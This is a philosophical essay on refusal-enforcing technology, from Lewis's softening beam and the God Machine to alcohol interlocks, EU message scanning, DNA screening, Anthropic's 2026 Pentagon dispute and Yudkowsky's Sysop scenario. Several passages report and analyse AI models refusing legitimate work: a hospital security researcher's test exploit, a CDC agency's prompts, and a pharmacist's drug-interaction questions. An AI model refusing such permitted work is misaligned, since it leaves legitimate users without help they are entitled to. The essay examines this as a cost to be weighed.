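It does much worse with other wrongs. A slap hurts and humiliates, but it may not prevent the victim from doing anything. A device that stopped slaps would then remove one of the attacker's possible actions without adding any to the victim's, so it would look like a pure loss. Taylor made a similar point by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. London's traffic lights probably stopped far more individual acts each day than the Albanian ban did, but nobody would conclude that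 Albania was the freer country.

Carter can reply that he never meant the count to settle every question. He thinks freedom is valuable partly for the particular things it lets people do, and partly just because they have it. The count measures how much freedom there is, and people can then decide how much weight to give it. But then a government can't decide from the count alone whether to make slapping impossible. It also has to consider how much slaps hurt and what good the freedom to slap does anyone.

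The count also omits what matters most to Brownsword. Carter excludes mental acts and decisions to hold back because they have no definite location in space and time. He would count a thirsty man's opportunity to take the juice, but not the man's decision to leave it alone because it isn't his. Lucy notes that agency includes such decisions, so by his own account the method misses part of agency.

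The method would be hard to apply to a whole society in any case, and Lucy mentions Carter's suggestion of rougher substitutes, such as an index of human freedom. Lucy also notes the irony that counting would be easiest in a society that monitored its members' every movement, which is also where technological management would flourish.

At the end of the article, Lucy considers the obvious reply that people lose only opportunities to break the law, which they have no reason to miss. He thinks someone could regret the loss only if agency has value even when people use it badly, or perhaps if there is a right to do wrong, and he leaves both questions open. But his thought experiment shows that technological management can also take away harmless and generous choices, and people can regret losing these without settling either question.

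### The God Machine

All these devices act on the world outside a person's head. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer, the God Machine, that acts inside the head. It monitors everybody's thoughts and removes a seriously immoral intention before the person can act on it. A man who has decided to murder his neighbour changes his mind without knowing that the machine caused the change. The machine ignores lesser wrongs such as petty lies.

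Savulescu and Persson argued that people could still choose to do right, because the machine does nothing when they do. This resembles Frankfurt's story of Black, who is ready to interfere with Jones but never has to. The argument works well for people who never decide to commit a grave wrong, but not for the would-be murderer, because the machine does interfere with his decision.

The British philosopher John Harris had already defended what he called the "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made people strong enough to stand but free to fall. Harris argued that there is no virtue in doing what one must, so people who can't choose badly can't be good. This is close to the chaplain's milder objection. Like the chaplain, Harris worried mainly about interference with people's motives.

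Danaher has criticised this kind of defence, including a version that Michael Hauskeller built around Burgess's Alex. Such a defence depends on two claims: that changing people's motives would destroy their moral freedom, and that keeping this freedom matters more than preventing the harm. Both can be doubted. A person who can't form a plan to murder may still have to choose, well or badly, between telling a painful truth and keeping quiet. And, as with Stalin and his prisoners, it is hard to see why a killer's freedom should matter more than his victim's life.

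In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) made a similar reply to Harris, arguing that the God Machine would leave people with a great deal of freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of the rest. This is convincing about how much freedom would remain. But a person might object more to having a machine in her head decide which options she may keep than to losing a few of them.

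Robert Sparrow's reply to them, *Better living through chemistry*, explains this objection with an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Sparrow argues that the God Machine could make people unfree in this sense even if it stepped in only when they chose to act immorally. This is consistent with the earlier point about Frankfurt's cases, because Jones can make a decision that is fully his own and still have good reason to want to be free of Black.

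Sparrow's objection can apply to softening beams too, if somebody controls when they soften. But after his beam goes soft, the man still knows what he tried to do. He can be ashamed of it and apologise, and his neighbour knows to be careful of him. The God Machine changes the murderer's motive, and he thinks he changed his own mind, so he has nothing to be ashamed of and may even be proud of his self-control.

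A man who knows that every beam will soften may also lose the intention to injure anyone with one, as Howsepian's principle suggests. He gives up the plan because he has learned a fact about beams and drawn a sensible conclusion from it, just as he might decide not to walk home if he found the bridge closed. The God Machine gives him no such fact to think about and removes his intention without involving his judgement.

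Some changes of motive do not bypass a person's judgement in this way. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* distinguishes treatments that help people understand morally relevant information from more controversial ones that act directly on emotions and motives. Even the second kind might make some people more autonomous. A man who hates his violent temper and asks a doctor for a drug to control it is deciding which of his desires to act on. If the drug works, he may find it easier to treat his neighbour well for the right reason. Alex, by contrast, still wants to hurt people after his treatment and holds back only because the thought of violence makes him ill.

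The man with the soft beam keeps his temper and his spite, but he can still change his mind for his own reasons. He can also complain about the beam and try to persuade other people that its makers were wrong to soften it. A machine that could remove his wish to hit his neighbour could also remove his wish to object.

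## Who decides what counts as harm, and what of justified rule-breaking?

In C. S. Lewis's thought experiment, a man who objected to the beam softening would have to complain to God, who knows why he swung it and is never wrong about whether he should have. A tool that refuses to be used for harm applies the judgement of a legislature, a company or an owner, any of which can prohibit the wrong things. If the rule is bad, a tool with a perfect sensor would still enforce it without error.

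People can agree on what a device does and still disagree about who needs protection from whom. In *Lex Machina*, Gavaghan (2017) describes metal studs that appeared outside a London block of flats in 2014, and sprinklers that some Auckland businesses installed in their doorways. Both kept homeless people from sleeping there. The owners presumably saw people sleeping in doorways as the harm, but an Auckland councillor called the sprinklers inhumane.

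### What Rich would weigh

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Rich listed what lawmakers should consider before they require such a device. His impossibility structures are required by a government, make a crime practically impossible instead of just risky, and apply to everyone. A device that braked every car at a red light would qualify. A red-light camera doesn't, because drivers can still run the light, and neither does a court-ordered ignition interlock, because it restricts only convicted drivers.

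The benefits go beyond preventing injuries. Police and courts can spend their time on other crimes, and the state saves the cost of prison, which Rich put at a little under $24,000 a year per inmate. Someone who is stopped from offending doesn't lose his job or family to a prison sentence. A device also works the same way for everyone, whereas police and prosecutors can be unfair in choosing whom to pursue. It may even strengthen the rule, if people come to see the act as something nobody does.

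Rich set these benefits against the interests of potential offenders, potential victims, third parties and society. Offenders have no legal right to commit crimes, but many laws also prohibit some harmless conduct. A speed limit restricts people who could safely drive faster, and the public may accept it partly because the police enforce it loosely. A device would end that leniency and might also collect information that insurers want. Potential victims lose some freedom if the government protects them by restricting what they can do, for example by making email providers block any message that contains a Social Security number. Third parties include manufacturers, who have to fit the device, and parents, who may want to make their own decisions about their children.

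Society pays for the technology and loses some of the moral teaching that punishment provides. Police might also stop looking for a crime once it became rare, which would leave the most determined offenders free to commit it.

Rich called drunk driving "low hanging fruit". It does severe harm, it can't happen without a machine, and the law defines it by a measurement. He never fully endorsed putting alcohol sensors in every new car, but he responded to most of his objections by proposing conditions. He wanted the sensors to be very accurate, tested every year, and paid for by the government. He also wanted each car to keep a record so that a driver could challenge a mistake afterwards.

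Rich also wanted the cut-off slightly below the legal limit, which would stop some people who could lawfully drive. He acknowledged the contrast with the old maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to convict one innocent person. He could accept stopping some lawful drivers because a person whose car won't start suffers much less than one who goes to prison. That is usually true, but it depends on why the person needs to drive.

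### Crimes that do some good

Suppose a woman has drunk three glasses of wine at home when a man breaks in and attacks her. She reaches her car, but its alcohol sensor won't let it start because she is over the limit. English courts have ruled on drivers who fled similar threats after drinking. In DPP v Bell (1992), a man who had been drinking drove off in terror from people chasing him, and the court accepted his defence because he went only a short way. In DPP v Jones (1990), a driver who had escaped an attack lost a similar defence because he drove all the way home without checking whether anyone was following. Judges can draw this distinction afterwards, when they know what happened, but a sensor has to act before the journey begins and can't detect from a driver's breath whether someone is chasing her.

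Rich's example was a husband who is over the limit when his wife goes into labour, but he was still wary of an emergency override. He thought that real emergencies with no other way out are extremely rare, and that drunk people are bad at judging whether they are in one. He also thought a sensor with no exceptions might persuade the husband to stay sober near the due date. This last argument doesn't apply to the woman, who had no reason to expect an attack.

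Breaking an unjust law can also do good as part of a protest. Rich mentions Americans who burned their draft cards during the Vietnam War, and civil rights activists who held sit-ins that the authorities treated as trespass. If a segregated lunch counter had had a door that opened only for white customers, Black students could still have stood outside with signs, but they could not have sat down at the counter and waited for the police. The owner could have kept them out without anyone having to drag them away in front of a photographer.

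Most lawmakers would probably have made an exception for the woman fleeing her attacker if they had thought of her, but a dissident can't expect one, because the law was meant to stop people like her.

### Laws that nobody can break

Rich also worried that a device could stifle debate about the law. If nobody can break a law, there will be no convictions to appeal against and no trials to make the public ask whether the law is fair. People may not realise that the government has taken an option away. Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving of breaking its ban on interracial marriage, and their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike the ban down in 1967. Appeals against convictions also ended Texas's laws against burning the flag and against gay sex.

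But people do sometimes notice. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented anyone from driving without a seat belt. The public outcry led Congress to prohibit the requirement, and nobody had to break a law to start that debate. Refusals can also lead to court cases. In Obergefell v. Hodges (2015), same-sex couples whom officials had refused marriage licences, or whose marriages from other states they had refused to recognise, won the right to marry throughout the United States. They could challenge the refusals without first being convicted of anything.

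Rich's worry is therefore most serious when people can't see the block, or when it affects only a small and unpopular group. The seat-belt device was obvious and annoyed millions of voters. If a printer reported a paper jam whenever someone tried to print a banned leaflet, its owner would probably complain about the printer rather than the block.

### A lawful need for an attack

A security researcher may need an exception even though she breaks no law. Suppose a hospital hires her to check that an update has closed a hole in its patient database. She can test this by writing a program that breaks in through the hole and running it on copies of the old and updated versions. If it gets into the old version but not the new one, the update has stopped that attack. But the same program could break into the database of any hospital that hadn't installed the update. A model that refuses to write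 it hinders thieves, but may also leave the researcher's hospital unsure whether its patients' records are safe.

Rich discusses this kind of problem separately from beneficial crimes. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, which a device can't measure perfectly, so he expects devices to block too much, too little, or both. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. To judge good faith, prosecutors can ask the researcher what she was doing and check her answer with the hospital, but a model may have only her account.

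### Is there a right to do wrong?

The driver and the dissident break the law but arguably do nothing wrong. *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is about people who do wrong but act within their rights. Waldron gives the example of a man who wins a lottery fairly, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Other people can tell him that he is behaving badly, but they have no right to stop him.

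Waldron argued that having a right to do something means other people have a duty not to interfere, so a person can have a right to do wrong. This seems contradictory if having a right to do something means it is morally fine. On his view, rights protect choices in parts of life that are especially important to people, such as politics and personal relationships. Many important choices in these areas can be wrong, so a right that never covered wrong choices would protect little except trivial ones.

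Nobody has a right to break a neighbour's skull, so a beam that softens to prevent it doesn't interfere with any right that Waldron would protect. In C. S. Lewis's world, the air also wouldn't carry insults. That might interfere with such a right, because a person may well have a right to insult someone even though they shouldn't.

But a right against interference doesn't entitle anyone to help. A wine merchant who disapproves of the lottery winner can decline to sell him champagne, and a man with a right to publish a cruel poem about his brother-in-law can't demand that an AI model write it for him. Waldron's argument gives him grounds to complain only if a tool stops him from writing or publishing it himself.

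### Declining and preventing

A tool that declines to help, unlike one that prevents people from acting, leaves them able to do whatever they could have done without it. If an AI model won't draft a dissident's leaflet, she can still write it herself. But she is worse off than she was with a typewriter if her word processor deletes what she writes.

Gavaghan gives a real example of prevention. In July 2009, during a dispute over publication rights, Amazon remotely deleted several e-books from customers' Kindles. This was like a bookshop going to customers' homes to take back books they had bought, which goes much further than no longer selling them.

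Whether a tool is declining to help or preventing an action depends on the circumstances. A car that won't start could be said only to decline to carry its driver, who is free to walk. But if she is running from an attacker, it prevents her escape about as effectively as a locked gate. The answer also depends on how easily she could find other help in time, and whether the tool belongs to her. Declining needs less justification than preventing. A gun dealer who is uneasy about a customer can send him away without proof, but the police should need good evidence before they take a gun he already owns.

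### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. The contract terms were looser than those for public users and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

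Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. WFMD reported that the Defense Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If that was accurate, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

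Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with it. In March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The courts have since reached different conclusions about the two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The court also found that the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, did not apply to the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think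 this law required hostile intent. They accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply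 chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). For now, defence contractors can use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon, and other government agencies can still use it (MeriTalk).

The two limits were promises in a contract. The department could have broken them, and Anthropic could neither see how it used Claude Gov nor shut the model down. A refusal that comes from a model's training is more like Lewis's softened beam, because a commander can't simply ignore it in an emergency. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court majority was concerned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic couldn't alter the model after delivering it.

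Hegseth's complaint about a veto would be fair if the department had no other suppliers, but he told Anthropic's leaders himself that it had many. The company was declining to help, not preventing the department from doing anything. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the appeals court's ruling that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". An elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, but that doesn't entitle it to a particular company's help. The department could have bought another model without trying to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's position would be harder to defend if every supplier insisted on the same limits, because a few executives would then be deciding for the whole country.

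### One model, different customers

A company might set different limits for different customers because a disease scientist, for example, may have good reasons to ask questions that the company wouldn't want its model to answer for a stranger. According to the California court, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025 when the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

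AI companies now limit who can use some capabilities of their most powerful models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, with Fable for general use and Mythos for approved customers. OpenAI likewise restricted the most powerful cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

This can help the security researcher more than any single setting could, because the company can check who she is and who employs her instead of judging her purpose from her words alone. But approved users can misuse their access or have their passwords stolen. A large security firm will also find it easier to get approval than a student who looks for flaws in her spare time.

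Vetting would help the dissident little, because she would have to give her name and explain her plans to a company whose records her government might be able to demand. Governments can get looser terms, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, so tiered access could give a state more help from AI than its critics get.

### Overrides, appeals and expiry dates

Other remedies also help some of these people much more than others.

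| Remedy | Driver fleeing an attacker | Dissident | Security researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded override | Yes, if it works at once | Rarely | Only if the company knows who she is |
| Appeal | No, too slow | Only to an independent body | Yes |
| Published rules | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry date | No | Eventually | A little |
| Access for vetted users | No | No | Yes |

Many hospitals let a doctor open a patient's records in an emergency without the usual permission, and check afterwards whether she had a good reason. A car could have a similar override. The woman could press a button that started the engine, let her drive a mile or two, and called the police, whom she would probably be glad to see. This would give her roughly the freedom that the court allowed in Bell.

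Rich's fear of abuse is still reasonable. If one in every 1,000 drivers the sensor blocks is in serious danger and presses the button, and 5% of the others press it too, there would be about 50 unjustified overrides for every justified one. The short distance and the certain visit from the police should deter many people, though drunk people may not think that far ahead. A dissident would face a different problem, because the record of the override could be used to convict her.

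An appeal is no use to someone who needs help immediately. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered a form of appeal in December 2025, under which the department would call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He thought this would give the company an approval role in military operations. A commander in the middle of an attack would understandably not want to phone a software company. A security researcher can often wait a day for an answer. An appeal might help a dissident if it went to a court that could strike down the law, but not if it went to the officials who wrote it.

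If the rules are published, the researcher can see what a model won't do and choose another before she starts work. A dissident can also prove that a block exists and find out who ordered it, which she would need to know to challenge it in court. Companies can say what they prohibit without explaining how they detect it. They have a good reason to withhold a full description of what a classifier looks for, because it would help people get round the classifier.

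An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless somebody renews it. This addresses Rich's fear that a law enforced by a device might stay the same even as public opinion changes, because legislators would have to defend the law again every few years. Expiry dates could suit company rules too. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons depended on what Claude could do reliably at the time, so the company should reconsider it as its models improve. Its objection to surveillance depended partly on gaps in the law, which Congress could close. The researcher might benefit if a block on her kind of work lapsed once most hospitals had installed the update.

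Expiry dates on bans work too slowly for a dissident who wants to hand out leaflets before next month's election, and a government that fears her will probably renew the ban anyway, so she needs a printer that doesn't enforce it.

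## What changes when refusal is built into shared infrastructure?

A dissident whose printer won't print her leaflet can look for another printer. Similarly, if only one merchant sold C. S. Lewis's beams, which soften in a fight, a man who wanted to hit his neighbour could buy his timber elsewhere. But if the air won't carry a sentence, nobody has another way to say it aloud. Lewis could ignore this difference because his God would soften every beam, but it matters to people who design tools that refuse, since they can build a refusal into one product or into something everybody shares, such as a messaging network or the operating system on most of a country's phones.

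### Products and infrastructure

Three questions help separate a product from infrastructure: whether the user has an alternative, whether she knows the tool has refused, and whether one decision binds everyone. A court-ordered ignition interlock is clearly a product. The driver can borrow another car, she knows hers won't start, and the court's decision binds only her. In Lewis's world, one decision by God silences every liar, and no liar has other air to use. He might not know that his words had failed to arrive, and could think his listener was ignoring him.

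WeChat, the main messaging app in China, has worked rather like this. In 2016 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that WeChat dropped messages containing certain keywords without telling the sender or the recipient. The filter applied to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, even if the users later moved abroad. A user who got no answer from a friend couldn't be sure the friend had received her question. Lewis thought people need a neutral medium to know one another at all, and a medium that secretly drops some of their messages serves that purpose badly.

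Refusal built into shared infrastructure is more effective, but its mistakes are more serious, because the people it blocks have no alternative. A thief can't pick another car if every car has an immobiliser, and someone whom a shared filter blocks by mistake can't avoid it by going elsewhere.

### Scanning private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains the proposal's most disputed part, the detection order, which would require a messaging service to scan what its users send. An independent authority could issue an order only if the service's own precautions had proved insufficient. An order could last up to 24 months for abuse images and up to 12 months for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes.

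To find known abuse images, a service turns each picture into a short digital fingerprint, which stays nearly the same if somebody resizes the picture. It then compares the fingerprint with those of images that investigators have confirmed as abuse. This matching is close to a fixed-condition refusal. Detecting new abuse images or grooming is closer to a judged refusal, because a program has to estimate what a picture shows or what an adult wants from a child.

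End-to-end encryption prevents a company from running either kind of search on its own computers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. Client-side scanning would get around this by checking the message on the user's device, for example just before the device encrypts it.

Scanning also goes further than Lewis's air, which only blocks the sound, because a service that finds an abuse image can both remove it and report the user.

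The regulation is still not law. Temporary rules let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. These rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, and member states' governments restored them on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. They now run until April 2028 and exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages voluntarily, according to netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

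Negotiators disagree about what should replace the temporary rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) describes a leaked German cable reporting that at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular users, with prior approval. In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages alone. But a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the express protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but that is far from certain.

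The case for scanning starts with the children in abuse images. Copies of these images can circulate for years, and neither the sender nor a willing recipient is likely to tell the police. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, argued that searching only individual suspects would be a mistake when the problem is so large. Searching only suspects also misses offenders whom nobody suspects yet.

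More than 600 scientists from 34 countries have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. They argue that fingerprint matching is easier to evade, and more likely to accuse innocent people, than its makers claim. They also say nobody can currently build a system that detects new images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. Even a far lower rate would flag many innocent people on a service that carries billions of messages. The foundation's technology chief, Dan Sexton, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

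The signatories compare scanning on the sender's device to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. The comparison fits a search for grooming better than a search for known images, because a program has to interpret private conversations to detect grooming. Fingerprint matching reveals nothing about a holiday photo that isn't on the list. But users have to trust whoever keeps the list, because they can't inspect the images and can't tell from a fingerprint whether it came from an abuse image or from a cartoon that a government dislikes.

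A law that covered encrypted apps would leave ordinary users with fewer alternatives than determined criminals have. A criminal could encrypt a file with separate software before attaching it to a message, while most people would keep using the app they had.

### Phones that block nude images

In August 2025 the Finnish company HMD launched the Fuse, a phone for children, in Britain. Its software, made by the British company SafeToNet, examines pictures on the phone itself and blocks nude ones in the camera, in messages and in live video. The child can't remove the software, but a parent who dislikes it can buy another phone.

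The British government wants a similar block on every child's phone and tablet. Its June 2026 plan, *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, would cover new and existing devices but would not affect adults who verify their age. The government gave Apple and Google three months to act voluntarily. Both companies already scan sensitive images for young users, but in September neither fully blocked the taking or sending of nude selfies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026). The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, then announced legislation without giving a timetable. The legislation was still in preparation on 10 November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026).

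A block of this kind can prevent harm that later punishment can't undo. If a blackmailer persuades a 14-year-old to undress in front of a camera, he can copy the picture within seconds and threaten her with it for years. He can't do either if the phone blocks the picture. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in Britain, thinks device restrictions could prevent some of the worst online abuse.

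Shabana Mahmood (2026), then the home secretary, also promised that the plan would involve "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting". If the law matches that promise, the phone will be more like Lewis's beam than a message scanner is, because it will block the picture without reporting anyone. The software will still make mistakes. A boy may be unable to photograph a rash for his doctor, and the software will have to distinguish a pornographic picture from a Renaissance painting in an art lesson.

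The privacy group Big Brother Watch calls such software spyware. It fears that innocent family photos will trigger false alarms and that governments will later use the same technology for wider surveillance. Calling it spyware seems unfair if nobody ever learns what the phone has blocked. The worry about later use is harder to dismiss, because the companies would already have built a system that examines every picture, and a new government would only have to change what the system looks for and who receives the results.

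Some campaigners want to extend the block to every device sold in Britain, so that none can show child sexual abuse images, according to LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain*. They have a good argument, since the Internet Watch Foundation found that 73% of the abuse material it analysed in 2025 was not self-generated and had probably come from adults' devices. A block on children's phones would do little about that material. In a poll, 80% of people supported such a block on their own devices and 5% opposed it. Nandy has said that the government is "actively looking at" the idea, according to LBC's *Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*.

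Nobody has a right to look at these images, so the extension would not take away any right from adults. But adults could no longer avoid the software by proving their age. Parliament could reduce the danger of later misuse by naming the prohibited material in the law, so ministers would need a new law to add anything else.

### DNA made to order

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies. Before making the DNA, many companies use software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee asks who the customer is and why she needs the DNA. A vaccine laboratory can usually give a satisfactory answer.

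The case for screening DNA orders is very strong. In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made live poliovirus from mail-order DNA, and in 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a similar way. Few people need the DNA of a deadly virus, and an order that reaches the wrong person could lead to an epidemic. When a company questions a harmless order, the customer usually faces only delay and paperwork.

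Screening has been patchy. Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but they don't make all the world's synthetic DNA. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

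Governments have moved slowly. In 2024 the United States told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise this policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal.

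While screening is voluntary, a customer refused by one company can try the next. Making screening compulsory would close that gap, but a student whom every company wrongly refused would have no lawful supplier.

| Refusal | Alternative | Does the user know? | Whom one decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered interlock | Another car | Yes | One driver |
| HMD Fuse | Another phone | Yes | One child |
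| British plan for phones | Hardly any | Yes | Everyone who hasn't proved that they are an adult |
| Voluntary message scanning in the EU | Encrypted apps | Not what is on the list | The users of one service |
| Voluntary DNA screening | Other suppliers | Usually | One company's customers |
| WeChat's filter, as of 2016 | Few in China | No | Every account registered with a mainland number |

The Fuse and the British plan use much the same technology, but the answers are very different for each. A tool that refuses harmful uses can therefore become infrastructure without working any differently, if a government requires it or one company comes to dominate the market.

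### Refusals that people can plan around

A refusal can be part of the stable world that Lewis thought free people need, if it is the same for everybody and people know about it in advance.

In the European Union, lorries over 3.5 tonnes have a device that stops the engine from pushing them beyond 90 kilometres an hour. The limit is public and stays the same regardless of who is driving or why. A haulier can therefore work out that 450 kilometres of motorway will take at least five hours, and promise a delivery time that allows for it. The limit will occasionally stop a driver from accelerating out of danger, but drivers who know about it in advance can leave more room to overtake.

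A pharmacist who asks an AI model about dangerous combinations of drugs may get no such warning. The model might answer her on Monday and refuse a very similar question on Thursday. The company may have changed a rule overnight, her questions on Tuesday may have looked suspicious, or a single word may have triggered the refusal. Asking a colleague to try won't tell her which, because the model may answer him for reasons unrelated to the rule. She can't promise a doctor an answer by noon, just as the carpenter beside Lewis's wicked man can't promise that his roof will stay up.

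The company could help the pharmacist by publishing its rules and giving notice before it changed them. But if criminals found a new way to get dangerous answers, waiting a month to block it would give them a month to use it. In emergencies, the company could change the rules without notice and tell users as soon as the change took effect, so that she would at least know why the tool responded differently on Thursday.

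A refusal that depends on judgement can also be predictable if people share that judgement. Regulars at a pub know roughly when the barman will stop serving a drunk customer, even without knowing how many drinks he allows, because most of them would stop at about the same point. A predictable refusal can still be a bad one, since a door that opens only for white customers is as predictable as a speed limiter.

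### One AI for the whole environment

In the most extreme case, one powerful AI would govern everything around people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed how to design an AI that would stay benevolent even if it became far more intelligent than humans. In this period Yudkowsky also described a hopeful outcome called the Sysop scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer system. The AI would act as an operating system for all the matter within human reach. It would let people do as they liked with what was theirs, but refuse any action that would harm someone else against her will.

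A man in this world could burn his own beams or build a house with them. Two boxers could hit each other, because both had agreed to fight. If the man swung a beam at a neighbour who had not agreed to it, the Sysop would keep the blow from hurting him.

This rule would not have to apply to thoughts as well as objects, as Lewis thought God's would, because a spiteful thought harms nobody until someone acts on it.

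The Sysop scenario does less for the carpenter, because his timber would behave differently depending on who was near it and what they had agreed to. He would have to trust the Sysop to judge correctly every time. The scenario also fails the tests for a product as completely as Lewis's air does, since nobody could go elsewhere and any mistake in the rule would apply to everyone.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Free to Optimize* is about a different danger, that a powerful helper might leave people nothing to do for themselves. He began with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He had once thought this foolish, since later judges ought to know more, but changed his mind when he learned that it makes the law predictable, so people can make contracts and plans. On this view, the law's purpose is to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own lives, not to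 make the world perfect.

He illustrated the danger with money. An AI forecasts that a man will earn $999,750, but it wants him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250. Another AI would give him $1,000,000 whatever he did. If *e* is what he would earn without help, he ends up with:

- AI that tops up his earnings: the larger of *e* and $1,000,000
- AI that gives a fixed sum: $1,000,000 + *e*

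The man in the example ends up with $1,000,000 under the top-up and $1,999,750 under the fixed sum. The fixed sum is a much bigger gift, but every dollar he earns still makes him a dollar richer. Under the top-up, he ends up with the same amount whether he would have earned $10 or $999,750. One of the essay's two imaginary speakers objects that the AI gives the man $250 and leaves, so he still has to earn the rest. The other replies that the AI had already predicted he would work, and would have given a lazy man the whole million.

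A God who prevents every injury resembles the AI that tops up earnings. However badly a man treats his neighbour, she ends the day unhurt, so her safety doesn't depend on him. Yudkowsky added that people who believe help is completely reliable may stop making an effort. Hasker has a similar worry about people who count on God to protect others.

His suggested solution was a world with better background rules that nobody adjusts for particular people. He observed that "people don't pray to gravity to ignore their airplanes", because they know gravity doesn't adapt to anyone. They learn how it works and build aircraft. The rules would have to be simple enough to understand, and he thought modern law already fails this test, since nobody can know all of it. A commenter on the essay added that people can predict human judges by reasoning as the judges would, but couldn't predict a god much cleverer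 than themselves this way.

Better rules of this kind would meet Lewis's objection about a stable common world. If human skulls could not break, wood would stay hard for everyone, and nothing would have to detect what the man with the beam intended. But a surgeon could no longer open a skull to remove a tumour. If the rule made an exception for her, something would have to tell surgeons from attackers, and people would again live under the kind of god that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. A reader of his essay raised the general problem that the improvements people want often involve ideas such as harm, which have no simple physical description, so it might take an intelligence to apply them.

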